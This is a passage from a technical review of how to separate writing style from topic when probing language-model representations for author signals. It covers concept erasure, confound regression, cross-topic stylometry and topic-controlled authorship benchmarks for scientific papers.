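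Adversarial training also has a more general weakness. Kumar, Tan and Sharma proved, under simplifying assumptions, that an encoder that keeps the unwanted property can do as well against the adversary as one that removes it, and better on the main task. In their experiments, adversarial training reduced the contradiction classifier's reliance on negation words but didn't eliminate it, and it made no significant difference on the tweets. The adversary's accuracy settled near κ rather than 50%, because the features for the main task also predict the unwanted property. Similarly, a probe could predict topic correctly 90% of the time from a representation that contained only Ito's and Weber's identities, so a topic score of 90% can't show whether topic is gone.

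### Linear erasure

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, removes a concept from a representation without a probe or retraining. It rescales the representation so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated, deletes the directions in which the class averages differ, and then undoes the rescaling. Among linear methods that make the class averages equal, it changes the representation least in mean squared distance.

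LEACE guarantees that every class has the same average representation afterwards. This is equivalent to zero covariance between the representation and the class, and it means that no linear classifier can have a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression. In a test on short biographies, logistic regression could no longer predict a person's gender from BERT's vectors, while accuracy at predicting their profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. LEACE also removes far less than INLP. To erase 18 parts of speech from BERT, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, while INLP deleted 360 without completely erasing them.

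The guarantee holds only for linear classifiers and for the data used to compute the averages. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used LEACE to erase facial attributes from four image models' representations of celebrity photographs. On the data used for the erasure, linear probes had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. On photographs of other people, their average AUROC for each model was between 0.538 and 0.554. A small neural network scored between 0.863 and 0.903, so most of the information remained in nonlinear form.

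When topic and author are correlated, erasing topic can also erase evidence of the author, even if only linear classifiers are considered. The style cue is +1 if the phrasing is typical of Ito and −1 if it is typical of Weber. It averages 0.48 on topic 1, where 74% of papers have Ito's phrasing, and −0.48 on topic 2. If the representation contains only this cue, the only linear way to make the two averages equal is to replace the cue with a constant. Erasing topic therefore lowers the AUROC of an author probe from 0.80 to 0.50, although the cue is equally reliable on both topics.

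If the representation contains both topic and the style cue, LEACE leaves one number, the cue minus 0.48 times the topic:

| Phrasing and topic | Value left | Papers by Ito | Papers by Weber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ito's phrasing, topic 2 | 1.48 | 8 | 18 |
| Ito's phrasing, topic 1 | 0.52 | 72 | 2 |
| Weber's phrasing, topic 2 | −0.52 | 2 | 72 |
| Weber's phrasing, topic 1 | −1.48 | 18 | 8 |

The average is now zero on both topics, as intended. But a linear probe can only rank papers from high to low, and most of the papers with the highest value are Weber's, so its AUROC is only 0.67. A flexible probe can treat each of the four values separately, so it recovers the topic without error and reaches an AUROC of 0.95 for the author, the same as before the erasure. Neither score correctly measures the author signal, since the style cue gives 0.80 by itself.

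Real representations have hundreds of dimensions, and with two topics LEACE deletes only one, so an author signal may well survive in the rest. But the control requires narrow topics, and LEACE can delete another dimension for each topic added. With 500 topics, it could delete 499 of SciBERT's 768 dimensions.

A linear author probe that still succeeds after linear erasure is nevertheless good evidence of an author signal. If the representation depended on the author only through topic, each author's average would be a mixture of the topic averages. LEACE makes the topic averages equal, so the authors' averages would be equal too, and a linear probe couldn't beat a constant guess. This again assumes that the topic labels are narrow enough. Some topic information will remain on new papers, as it did for the photographs, so the score should be clearly above chance to count as evidence. A score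 near chance is much less informative, because the erasure may have removed the author signal.

### Confound regression in brain decoding

Neuroscientists who use brain scans to predict what a person is thinking about often use confound regression. They use linear regression to predict each measurement from the confound, then keep only the residuals, the part that the confound doesn't explain.

*Family lexicon*, a study of how the brain represents familiar people and places, controlled for name length this way because the names of participants' own friends and towns couldn't be matched for length in advance. For each train-test split, it fitted the regression on the training set only and used the residuals of both sets.

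Fitting the regression on all the data at once makes its residuals exactly uncorrelated with the confound over the whole sample. If the residuals happen to correlate positively with the confound in the training set, they must correlate negatively with it in the test set. A classifier that learns the training pattern will then be systematically wrong on the test set, and it can score below chance when the confound and the label are closely related. Fitting the regression on the training set alone avoids this bias.

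Regressing topic out doesn't avoid the other problems. For Ito and Weber, it turns the style cue into the cue minus 0.48 times the topic, which is also what LEACE left when the representation contained both. Here the representation contained only the cue, so the regression has added topic to it. A flexible topic probe's accuracy rises from 74% to 100%. A flexible author probe's AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.95 because the probe can now use topic to recognise the author. A linear author probe's AUROC falls to 0.67, so the bias can go either way depending on the probe.

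He and colleagues observed the first of these effects in chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. They regressed out the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, and then tried to detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. With three image models, a small neural network's AUROC was 0.066 to 0.142 higher after the regression than before.

The main alternative is counterbalancing, where researchers drop or repeat examples until the confound is equally common in each class. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* compared it with confound regression, treating sex and recruitment site as confounds. For each method, it checked whether the brain data predicted drinking, whether they predicted sex or site, and whether sex or site alone predicted drinking. Researchers could run the same checks on an author probe. Regression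 leaves the papers and their authors unchanged, so topic alone still identifies Ito or Weber 90% of the time, and any topic information left in the representation still helps the probe. Counterbalancing reduces that rate to 50%, but it needs enough papers on the unusual topics.

### Erasing topic within each author

He and colleagues traced the damage to the covariance that linear erasure removes. The covariance between a representation and topic has two parts. One comes from differences between topics within each author's work, and the other exists only because the authors differ and prefer different topics. For the style cue, the first part is zero and the second is 0.25 × 1.2 × 1.6 = 0.48, where 1.2 is the difference between the authors' average cues, 1.6 is the difference between their average topics, and 0.25 comes from having equal numbers of papers by each. Ordinary LEACE removes both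 parts, and the second contains author signal.

Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE, removes only the first part. Their task was a diagnosis and the unwanted property was the chest tube. For an author probe, the author takes the place of the diagnosis and topic that of the tube. A linear author probe for Ito and Weber would then have these AUROCs:

| The representation contains | Unchanged | Topic erased by LEACE | Topic regressed out | Topic erased within authors |
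|---|---|---|---|---|
| topic only | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| style cue only | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| topic and style cue | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Only the method in the last column is right in every row. It works here because both authors have written on both topics, so the method can estimate how topic changes the representation when the author stays the same.

In the X-rays, 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, against 11% of those without one. A linear probe for the diagnosis had an AUROC of 0.907 on the original representation, 0.731 after ordinary LEACE and 0.865 after the conditional version. A small neural network's AUROC fell by at most 0.021 with either method, so ordinary LEACE had mostly hidden the diagnosis from linear probes. Both versions left the tube detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.767, down from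 0.870. On the celebrity photographs, where most attributes were only weakly correlated, the conditional version's advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Author and topic are probably correlated strongly enough for the method to help, but data will be scarce. He and colleagues had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from only about 100 images with a tube but no collapsed lung, and they attributed some of the remaining leakage to this. Ito has written ten papers on topic 2, so an eraser for scientific authors would have to pool papers from many authors and assume that a change of topic affects each author's papers in roughly the same way.

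### Nonlinear erasure

Newer methods try to hide a property from nonlinear probes as well. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) projects the representation onto fewer dimensions, and the fewer it keeps, the harder the property is to recover. In its standard form, the method had difficulty removing strong linear signals unless it kept very few dimensions. It will probably have the same difficulty with topic, which a linear probe reads from SciBERT almost without error.

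*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) erased gender from representations of short biographies, then tested the result with three other types of probe. The probes recovered gender in 54.3% to 56.8% of cases, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. Profession could still be predicted with 73.3% to 75.4% accuracy. On another dataset, the best of the three probes was still about 7 points above the baseline. A leak of that size could be mistaken for a weak author signal.

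Even a perfect eraser would be unsuitable here, because removing every trace of topic would also remove the style cue. He and colleagues proved that if two labels are correlated, a representation with no information about one of them can't contain a cue to the other that works independently of the first. The style cue works independently of topic in this way.

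## What authorship studies learned from testing across topics

A researcher can choose texts in which topic doesn't reveal the author, instead of erasing topic from a representation. Researchers in stylometry, the measurement of writing style, have tried this for about two decades. Their main task is to identify a text's author, and they encountered the topic confound long before anyone probed a language model.

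### Function words, punctuation and character sequences

A stylometric feature is anything measurable in a text that might differ between writers. Researchers have traditionally used function words such as "of", "but" and "would". These words appear often in nearly every text, so their frequencies can be estimated reliably, and writers probably choose them without much thought. Punctuation has similar advantages. The survey *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (Wang, 2023) describes an experiment in which eight Dutch literature students wrote on set topics. A classifier choosing between two of the students was right 81.5% of the time with 60 function words, and 88.1% with 50 function words and eight punctuation marks.

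Researchers also count short sequences of characters, such as "sty", "tyl", "yle" and "les" in the word "styles". These sequences reflect many of a writer's habits, including word endings, spelling variants and punctuation, but they also reflect the subject. Wang points out that if a writer's known texts are mostly about theatre, the pair "th" will be unusually common in them, and a classifier may then attribute other people's texts about theatre to that writer.

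Which character sequences best identify an author depends on whether the topic changes between training and test. On a corpus where the topic stayed the same, sequences from the middle of words were among the best, at 61.0% accuracy, and sequences with a punctuation mark in the middle were the worst, at 12.4%. On newspaper articles where the topic changed, the punctuation sequences did best, at 46.1%.

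### Dropping the features that vary with topic

Keeping only features that should be independent of topic doesn't necessarily remove information about topic. Mikros and Argiri tested this approach in *Investigating topic influence in authorship attribution* (2007), using 200 Greek newspaper articles by two authors, who had each written 50 on culture and 50 on politics. They computed 68 measures that are in theory independent of topic, including the frequencies of ten function words and 32 letters, word and sentence lengths, and vocabulary richness. From these measures, a linear classifier identified the author of 96% of the articles and the topic of 79.5%, even though it was given no content words.

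They then tested whether each measure differed between authors and between topics, and whether the difference between authors changed with the topic. Four of the ten function words, including the Greek for "not" and "will", differed between topics. Average sentence length was about the same for both topics, but one author wrote longer sentences than the other on culture and shorter ones on politics. Nine letters varied with topic, perhaps because a subject's terms tend to begin with certain letters.

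Only 22 measures differed between the authors without depending on topic. Judging by the test results, these were 15 letters, five word lengths, the word for "and", and the ratio of content words to function words. With these measures alone, topic accuracy fell to 49%, which is chance level, while author accuracy fell only to 93%.

So two writers can differ in ways that have little to do with broad topic. Because each author wrote equally often on both topics, knowing the topic couldn't have helped identify the author. The small drop from 96% to 93% therefore reflects only the loss of the 46 discarded measures. It doesn't show how much an author classifier would rely on topic when author and topic are correlated, as they are for Ito and Weber.

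The 49% is also partly a product of the method. Mikros and Argiri discarded the measures that differed between topics in these 200 articles, then tried to classify the same 200 articles by topic. The remaining measures might still reveal something about topic in new articles. The articles' two authors also apparently wrote for different newspapers, so some of the 22 measures may reflect house style. These measures won't necessarily work for other authors or subjects, since Mikros and Argiri expected the link between letters and topics to change unpredictably between corpora. Wang goes further and argues that no feature is inherently independent of topic, because this also depends on how researchers encode it, score it and split the texts.

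### Switching topics between training and test

Altakrori, Cheung and Fung (2021), in *The Topic Confusion Task*, made topic misleading. They collected 508 articles by 13 Guardian writers on four topics: politics, society, the UK and the world. In each run, they split 12 of the writers into two groups of six and trained a classifier on the first group's articles about one topic and the second group's articles about another. They then tested it on articles by the same writers with the two groups' topics switched.

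If the classifier picks a wrong author from the right group, topic did not cause the error, because that author's training articles were on a different topic from the test article. If it picks an author from the other group, topic may have caused the error, because all of that group's training articles were on the test article's topic. A classifier that detects only topic would make only cross-group errors.

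Altakrori and colleagues attribute cross-group errors to the change of topic, but some would occur without it. Of the 11 wrong authors, five are in the true author's group and six are in the other, so errors unrelated to topic should include about 1.2 cross-group errors for every same-group error. The last column of the table subtracts these expected cross-group errors as a rough correction. The figures are percentages of test articles, averaged over 100 arrangements of authors and topics.

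| Features | Correct | Same-group errors | Cross-group errors | Cross-group errors probably due to topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 371 stylometric features | 63.1 | 15.7 | 21.2 | 2.4 |
| Stylometric features and part-of-speech sequences | 79.6 | 8.4 | 12.1 | 2.0 |
| Character sequences | 70.1 | 6.8 | 23.2 | 15.0 |
| Word sequences | 62.5 | 7.9 | 29.6 | 20.1 |
| Masked word sequences, stylometric features and part-of-speech sequences | 83.3 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
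| Frozen BERT with a trained classifier | 33.1 | 19.9 | 47.0 | 23.1 |
| A separate RoBERTa model for each author | 57.8 | 7.1 | 35.1 | 26.6 |

Part-of-speech sequences are patterns such as article, adjective, noun. For the masked version, Altakrori and colleagues replaced the letters of less common words with asterisks before counting word sequences. This combination did best. Stylometric features alone attributed fewer articles correctly than character sequences did, but topic caused few of their errors. The errors arose mainly because these features capture only part of a writer's style.

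The frozen BERT model most resembles an author probe, because only the classifier on top of it was trained. It attributed a third of the articles correctly and put nearly half in the wrong group. Altakrori and colleagues suggest that language models give similar vectors to words with similar meanings, such as "color" and "colour", and so lose distinctions that could reveal the author. The classifier also had only about ten training articles per author, though the other methods had no more.

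An ordinary cross-topic test, which uses topics absent from training, can fail to detect this reliance on topic. In such a test, a method using part-of-speech sequences was right 71.0% of the time, and a BERT-based version of the author-by-author method was right 71.1% of the time. When the topics were switched, the part-of-speech method scored 72.0%, but the BERT method fell to 52.1%.

For Ito and Weber, the task would mean training a probe only on Ito's papers on topic 1 and Weber's on topic 2, then testing it on the unusual papers. A score above 50% would be strong evidence of an author signal, because the broad topic can only lower the score. A low score wouldn't rule out an author signal. Topic predicts the author perfectly in this training set, so the probe would probably rely on topic even if the representation also contained the style cue.

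A few exceptions in the training data may help a good deal. Wang describes a similar switch with fan fiction, in which a classifier based on character sequences fell from 100% to 44.6%. A different classifier, which also used masked text, lost less than 4 points when the training texts included a few examples of the reverse pairing. Ito's ten papers on topic 2 could therefore help training more than their number suggests.

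### Pairs from the same conversation

Most learned representations of style come from authorship verification, where a model predicts whether two texts have the same author. The model computes a vector for each text and measures how close the two vectors are, so it can also compare texts by authors who were absent from its training data. Topic helps the model predict authorship if texts by the same author tend to have similar subjects and texts by different authors usually don't.

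Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, controlled for this by changing the different-author pairs. They trained RoBERTa on comments from 100 Reddit forums, arranged in triplets. Each triplet had an anchor comment, a second comment by the same author, and a third by someone else. Training reduces the loss

max(0, d(anchor, same author) − d(anchor, other author) + 0.5),

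where d is the cosine distance, which is small when two vectors point in similar directions. The loss is zero once the same author's comment is closer to the anchor than the other comment is, by a margin of at least 0.5.

If the third comment, which is by a different author, can come from anywhere in the data, it is usually about a different subject from the anchor, so the model can reduce the loss by grouping comments by subject. If it comes from the same conversation as the anchor, a shared subject no longer indicates a shared author. Wegmann and colleagues built three sets of 210,000 training triplets, drawing the third comment from anywhere in the data, from the same forum as the anchor, or from the same conversation. They kept the other two comments the same in all three sets, and trained models both on the triplets and on pairs split from them. The table gives the AUROC of the pair-trained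 models. The triplet-trained models were within 0.02 of these figures.

| Different-author pairs in training | Tested on unrestricted pairs | Tested on pairs from the same forum | Tested on pairs from the same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original RoBERTa) | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Unrestricted | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Same forum | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Same conversation | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

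The model trained on unrestricted pairs did best on the usual test, but its AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.58 when the different-author pairs came from the same conversation. A high verification score can therefore come largely from topic.

The size of the drop probably exaggerates this a little. In the hardest test, comments by different authors always share a conversation, but comments by the same author do so only 27% of the time. Similar subjects are then a sign of different authors, so a model that has learned the opposite will be misled, as in the topic confusion task. The model trained on same-conversation pairs could have learned to exploit this pattern, but Wegmann and colleagues think it learned more than that, because its scores hardly varied between the three tests.

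Another test measured whether the models matched sentences by style or by content. A model had to match a sentence either to one in the same style about something else, or to a paraphrase in a different style, such as a formal version of an informal sentence. The original RoBERTa matched by style only 5% of the time. Triplet training raised this to 24% with unrestricted comments, 32% with comments from the same forum and 42% with comments from the same conversation, so even the best model matched by content more often than by style. Restricting comments to the same conversation therefore gave a better style representation, though the verification scores of 0.68 and 0.69 barely differ.

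Comparing comments from the same conversation doesn't remove all content clues to authorship either. Wegmann and colleagues note that if one comment mentions "my husband" and another "my wife", different people probably wrote them.

### Test topics that resemble the training topics

A cross-topic test also needs test topics that differ from the training topics in content, not only in label. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong, 2024) defines "topic leakage" as similarity between test and training topics. The study used fan fiction, where the topic label is the original work a story builds on. Random topic selection put "X-Men: Evolution" in the training set and "X-Men: The Movie" in the test set, although the two topics had a cosine similarity of 0.97.

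They proposed a way to choose topics that are less alike:

1. Compute a vector for each text with Sentence-BERT, a language model that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, and average the vectors for each topic.
2. Start with the topic that has the lowest average similarity to all the others.
3. Score every remaining topic by multiplying its average similarity to the topics already chosen by its highest similarity to any of them. Add the topic with the lowest score.
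4. Repeat step 3 until there are enough topics, and discard the rest.

The score includes the highest similarity because a topic can be unlike most of the chosen topics but almost identical to one of them.

Sawatphol and colleagues chose 70 of about 4,000 topics this way and compared the result with five random selections of 70. They ranked five verification models on ten train-test splits of each selection. The rank correlation between splits averaged 0.92 for the dissimilar topics and 0.86 for the random selections, which ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. The rankings differed mostly in the order of the two best models, one based on character sequences and the other on text compression. The character-sequence model usually ranked higher on dissimilar topics, with an average rank of 1.2 against 1.9, but the two were nearly tied on random topics, at 1.5 and 1.6, so a researcher could easily have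 picked either as the better model.

More stable rankings aren't necessarily more accurate, because a bias present in every split would also keep them stable. The improvement in stability disappeared with 100 topics, where the correlation was 0.84. Sawatphol and colleagues also built a topic-only baseline that masked the most frequent words and compared the rest. Its AUROC fell only from 0.96 on random topics to 0.95 on dissimilar ones, so selecting dissimilar topics probably hadn't removed most of the help from topic.

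Some of the unmasked words may reflect the author's own habits. But testing on new topics doesn't prevent a verification model from using topic, because the model compares two test texts with each other. If an author's texts tend to share a subject, the model can do well by detecting similar subjects, even ones absent from training. Wang notes that in these fan-fiction tasks, same-author pairs were closer in topic than different-author pairs.

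Testing on new topics is more useful for a probe with a fixed list of authors, because the links between authors and topics that the probe learned in training no longer apply, apart from any leakage. A comparison of how close two papers' representations are needs different-author pairs that share a topic, as the pairs from Reddit conversations did.

### Content that remains in style representations

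Recent style models still encode a good deal of content. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared 40 models on 96 datasets, and none was best overall. Four of the style models it tested illustrate the trade-off. LUAR and STAR learn to group texts by author without strictly controlling for topic. CISR is the model from Wegmann and colleagues, and StyleDistance learns from artificial examples designed to separate style from content.

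| Model | Finding an author's other texts (mean of 1/rank) | Verification when topic can help (AUROC) | Verification when it can't (AUROC) | Preference for style over content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR (CRUD version) | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 11% |
| STAR | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 14% |
| CISR | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 32% |
| StyleDistance | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 44% |

LUAR and STAR are clearly better than StyleDistance and CISR at finding an author's other texts and at verification when topic can help, but worse when it can't. The gap between StyleDistance and CISR in the last column is less certain, because StyleDistance was trained on two of the datasets used there. Without those datasets, the gap shrinks to about 2 points.

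Rivera Soto and colleagues also found that ordinary language models encode a good deal of style. They trained linear probes to sort texts into five equal groups by features such as counts of different parts of speech. RoBERTa averaged 57.9%, the same as StyleDistance, while guessing would give 20%. Like RoBERTa, SciBERT was trained to predict missing words, so a probe may well find style in its vectors too.

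Whether a classifier learns to use style depends on its training data. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, studied this with English translations of the Bible, which express the same content in different styles. Their measure of overlap is

α = 1 − I(C;S) / H(S),

where C is the passage, S is the translation and H(S) is the uncertainty about the translation in bits. At α = 0 every passage appears in only one translation, so the content gives the answer. At α = 1 every passage appears in all of them, so it gives no help. With topic in place of the passage and author in place of the translation, Ito and Weber's papers have an α of 1 − 0.53 = 0.47.

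Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa to tell two translations apart at different levels of content overlap, α. The classifier trained at α = 0 was right 94.9% of the time on test data with the same overlap, but only 55.3% on data with full overlap, where guessing gives 50%. A classifier trained with full overlap scored 86.7% on the same full-overlap data. The two styles were therefore easy enough to distinguish, but the first classifier had mostly failed to learn them because it could tell the translations apart by content. Training at α = 0.4 raised accuracy on the full-overlap data to 75.5%, and training at α = 0.6 raised it to 81.8%.

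They then froze each classifier and used a linear probe on its vectors to match passages between translations. The probe succeeded more than 70% of the time after training at α = 0 and less than 10% of the time after training at α = 1. Training had gradually removed content that no longer helped the classifier. Because a probe can't change a frozen scientific model, it can only give topic less weight, and to learn to do so it needs training papers in which topic is a poor guide to the author.

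### What carries over to scientific papers

Topic matching also applies to scientific papers, but they don't come with conversation labels. Wegmann and colleagues suggest pairing texts with similar semantic embeddings, which could also work for papers. The usual substitute is to match papers by field, but this may be too broad, because sharing a field is more like sharing a forum than a conversation.

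Scientific papers will lack many of the cues that are useful in online writing. When Wegmann and colleagues sorted comments by their style vectors, the clearest patterns were a lower-case "i", the type of apostrophe, line breaks and missing final punctuation. Copy-editing and typesetting remove or standardise most of these. Any that survive may come from the journal, a laboratory's template or the software that extracted the text, so a researcher could mistake them for an author or institution signal in a probe's results.

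Short texts make this harder. According to one estimate cited by Wang, reliable attribution of English novels takes about 5,000 words, far more than an abstract contains. Full texts or several papers per author would help, and the papers should cover different topics. In an experiment with four training texts per author, classifiers did better on a new topic in all 24 comparisons when those texts covered several topics instead of one.

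Comparisons should match genre as well as topic. Wang also describes a study in which 21 students each wrote on six topics in six genres. Attribution was 94% accurate on a new topic but only 82% in a new genre. Some scientists mostly write reviews, theory or descriptions of methods, so comparing a review with an experimental report on the same topic could reveal the genre instead of the author.

Multiple authorship is probably the hardest problem. Stylometry normally assumes that one person wrote each text, and Wang describes research on collaborative texts as limited. A senior scientist's name may appear on papers drafted by many students, who share the scientist's questions, methods and datasets more than the scientist's phrasing. That scientist's author signal may be hard to distinguish from an institution signal. Single-author papers would avoid this, but in many fields they are rare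 and unusual in other ways.

A comparison of 12 verification methods covered by Wang provides some direct evidence from scientific papers. The best method scored 0.792 on pairs of papers written an average of 15.6 years apart. The score is a form of accuracy that gives some credit for leaving hard cases undecided. On Reddit texts with mismatched topics, no method scored above 0.533. Scientific style may be unusually stable, but scientists also tend to stay in their fields, so topic could account for much of the difference. The texts also differed in other ways.

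Rewriting the papers could help separate these explanations. In a study that Wang reviews, heavy rewriting by a language model reduced attribution accuracy on blogs by 66.5 points. It made no significant difference on articles by Reuters journalists, who each cover a fixed subject, and the researchers concluded that the journalists were identified by their topics. Most scientists are more like those journalists than like bloggers. If an author probe did just as well after a language model reworded every paper, it would be relying mainly on what the papers say, which includes their topic and the author's way of framing a problem.

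## Scholarly text with the topic held fixed

Researchers have held the topic of scientific papers roughly fixed in two ways. One group sampled passages from the same field. Another had a language model rewrite abstracts, which keeps most of a paper's content and replaces the author's wording.

### Passages from the same field

*HALvest-Contrastive* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2024) is an authorship test built from HAL, a French open-access repository. Each item is a triplet of short English passages. The anchor and the positive come from different papers by exactly the same set of authors. The negative comes from a paper in the same field that shares no author with the anchor's paper. A model gets the triplet right if it rates the positive as more similar to the anchor than the negative is, so guessing is right half the time. About 51% of the triplets have a single author, which is unusual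 for scientific text and helpful here, because in the rest any signal belongs to a team and may partly be an institution signal.

To check for topic, Kulumba and colleagues used BM25, a search-engine formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words the most weight. They compared their test with a looser one in which the positive could come from the anchor's own paper. The table gives accuracy in per cent by passage length, with a RoBERTa model trained on authorship for comparison:

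| Method and test | 2 sentences | 4 sentences | 6 sentences | 8 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, positive may come from the same paper | 68.2 | 79.3 | 85.0 | 89.1 |
| BM25, positive from another paper | 60.2 | 68.4 | 73.7 | 78.2 |
| RoBERTa, positive from another paper | 82.3 | 88.1 | 90.2 | 90.8 |

Kulumba and colleagues take BM25's drop as evidence that they have removed the topical shortcut. But BM25 still beats guessing by 18 points on four-sentence passages and by 28 on eight-sentence passages. Common words such as prepositions are unlikely to explain this, since BM25 gives them so little weight. Two papers by the same people often belong to one line of research and share its technical terms. Taking the positive example from another paper removes the terms peculiar to one paper, but not those of the authors' speciality.

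The fields are also very broad. There are only 13, and computer science alone has 148,000 papers in the full collection. If Ito and Weber are both computer scientists, they count as matched in the test. Counting ties as half right, a model that detects only their two topics would be right 90% of the time when the anchor is on its author's usual topic and 10% of the time otherwise. With 90% of anchors on the usual topic, its overall accuracy would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

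On the real data, E5, a general-purpose model trained to match texts by meaning, got a similar 78.9% of the four-sentence triplets right without any training on authorship. Some of this accuracy may come from style, but topic clearly still helps when texts are matched only by field.

Choosing a negative on exactly the anchor's topic would overcorrect. The negatives would then share the anchor's topic in every triplet, but Ito's positives would share it in only 82%, so a model that detects only topic would score 41%. The negative should be as close to the anchor in topic as the positive is. Researchers could use E5's similarity scores to choose such negatives, though this would also remove any stylistic differences those scores reflect.

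### Searching a larger collection

Kulumba and colleagues also set a harder task, in which a model ranks a large collection of passages by their similarity to the anchor. Recall@20 is the share of anchors for which a passage by the same authors appears in the top 20. Their models all started from ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT, and trained on the same triplets, but differed in how they compared two passages.

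With mean pooling, the model averages the vectors of all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each passage and takes the cosine similarity of the two averages. With late interaction, it keeps a vector for every token. For each token in the anchor, it finds the most similar token in the other passage, and then it adds up these similarities:

s(a, p) = Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, pⱼ)

Here aᵢ and pⱼ are the token vectors of the anchor and the other passage. A patch-level version first averages each pair of neighbouring tokens. The last column below gives triplet accuracy on fan fiction, which the models were not trained on.

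| Model | Recall@20 | Recall@100 | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 0.121 | 0.294 | 0.520 |
| Trained with mean pooling, scored with late interaction | 0.147 | 0.328 | – |
| Late interaction | 0.485 | 0.678 | 0.719 |
| Patch-level late interaction | 0.497 | 0.700 | 0.740 |
| E5, not trained on authorship | 0.167 | 0.269 | 0.628 |

E5 reached a Recall@20 of 0.167, higher than the model trained on authorship with mean pooling. One reason is that authors tend to write within their specialities. Another is that the ranking task doesn't seem to match candidates by field. In a sample of 1,000 candidate passages, random pairs shared a field only 20% of the time, so a model could rule out most wrong answers from the field alone.

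Training also rewards the model for attending to field. The loss compares each anchor with about 256 negatives, nearly all from other triplets in the same batch, regardless of field. Kulumba and colleagues found that 61% of the wrong answers the patch-level model ranked highly were from the anchor's field.

E5's low recall is compatible with its 78.9% on triplets. A model that ranks the right answer above each wrong one with probability 0.789 will, on average, place 211 out of 1,000 wrong answers above the right one. E5 probably ranks the right answer in the top 20 only when two papers by the same authors are unusually close in subject. Its recall also rises less than mean pooling's between the top 20 and the top 100, which fits this explanation.

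Kulumba and colleagues argue that recognising authors is different from matching meanings. They point out that E5's average similarity was only 0.029 higher for passages by the same authors than for passages by different authors, compared with 0.30 higher for their mean-pooling model. However, E5's similarity scores lie in a narrow range, so even a small gap can put the right passage first, as it did in nearly four fifths of triplets.

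The late-interaction results are better evidence for their claim. Recall@20 was 0.485, almost three times E5's, and scoring E5 with late interaction only raised its recall to 0.203. The advantage therefore comes mainly from training on authors. Some of what the model learned also carried over to fan fiction, where knowledge of scientific specialities is useless. E5 scored 0.628 there, which indicates that similar content can still help, but late interaction did better.

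### Style features and the layers that use them

*Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (May 2026) investigates the fourfold gap between mean pooling and late interaction. The mean-pooling model might lack information about style, or it might have it but not use it.

The study trained linear probes at each of ModernBERT's 23 layers to predict nine features of a passage: word length, capitalisation, vocabulary variety, punctuation, function words, sentence length, hedging, citations and connectives such as "however". It used 10,000 passages for training and 2,000 for testing, and scored each probe by R², the share of a feature's variation that the probe can predict.

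The results were almost identical for all the models. The best R² for average word length was between 0.575 and 0.580, including for E5, and the best R² for the frequency of "we" was between 0.493 and 0.505. The profiles across layers also looked the same, so training on authorship apparently hadn't created these features. The study concludes that style is readable at every layer of every model, and that the models differ in how they use it.

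These probes predict style features, not authors. Average word length depends on a subject's terminology as well as on the writer, and the use of "we" depends on the field and the number of authors. The probes also take the average of the token vectors as input, even for the late-interaction model. Features such as average word length can still be predicted from that average, but the probes would miss any information found only in the separate token vectors.

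The nine probes seem to have missed something. If the two models differed only in how they used the same information, scoring the mean-pooling model with late interaction should close most of the gap. But this raised its Recall@20 only from 0.121 to 0.147, so training must have changed the token vectors in ways that the probes didn't detect. The study includes the caveat that its probes don't show the models' full representations to be equivalent.

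To find out which layers matter for recognising authors, the study used activation patching, an experiment in which researchers replace part of a network's internal state and observe the effect on its output. For each triplet and each layer, it works as follows:

1. The model encodes the positive. The researchers save its vectors at every layer and compute its similarity to the anchor.
2. The model encodes the negative, and the researchers compute its similarity to the anchor.
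3. The model encodes the negative again, but at the chosen layer the researchers replace its vectors with those saved from the positive. The remaining layers continue from there and produce a new similarity score.
4. The researchers check whether the replacement has restored the correct ranking.

If it has, the chosen layer is supposed to contain the information the model needs to recognise the author. The study repeated this on 148 triplets from the ten most frequent sets of authors with at least four papers, using passages of about 130 tokens each. The triplets fell into three tiers, and the table shows how often each model got them wrong before any patching. The pooled model here combines several layers before averaging, and it was only slightly better at retrieval than plain mean pooling.

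| Tier | Pooled | Late interaction | Patch-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: negative from the same field, by entirely different authors (50 triplets) | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| B: negative shares at least one author with the anchor (50 triplets) | 44% | 36% | 34% |
| C: positive from a different field, negative from the anchor's field (48 triplets) | 12.5% | 4.2% | 4.2% |

Tier C is the strictest test of topic because a model that detected only the field would get every triplet wrong. The late-interaction model got 46 of the 48 right, so it can recognise these authors by something other than their broad field.

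The result may still reflect a narrower shared subject. A team that publishes in both statistics and biology may be working on the same problem in both, so its papers would share terms across the two fields. E5 or BM25 scores on these triplets would show how far similar content could explain the result, but the study doesn't report them. The 48 triplets also come from at most ten teams, so they are not independent. In tier B, the study attributes the errors to the shared author's style, but shared research interests could cause the same errors.

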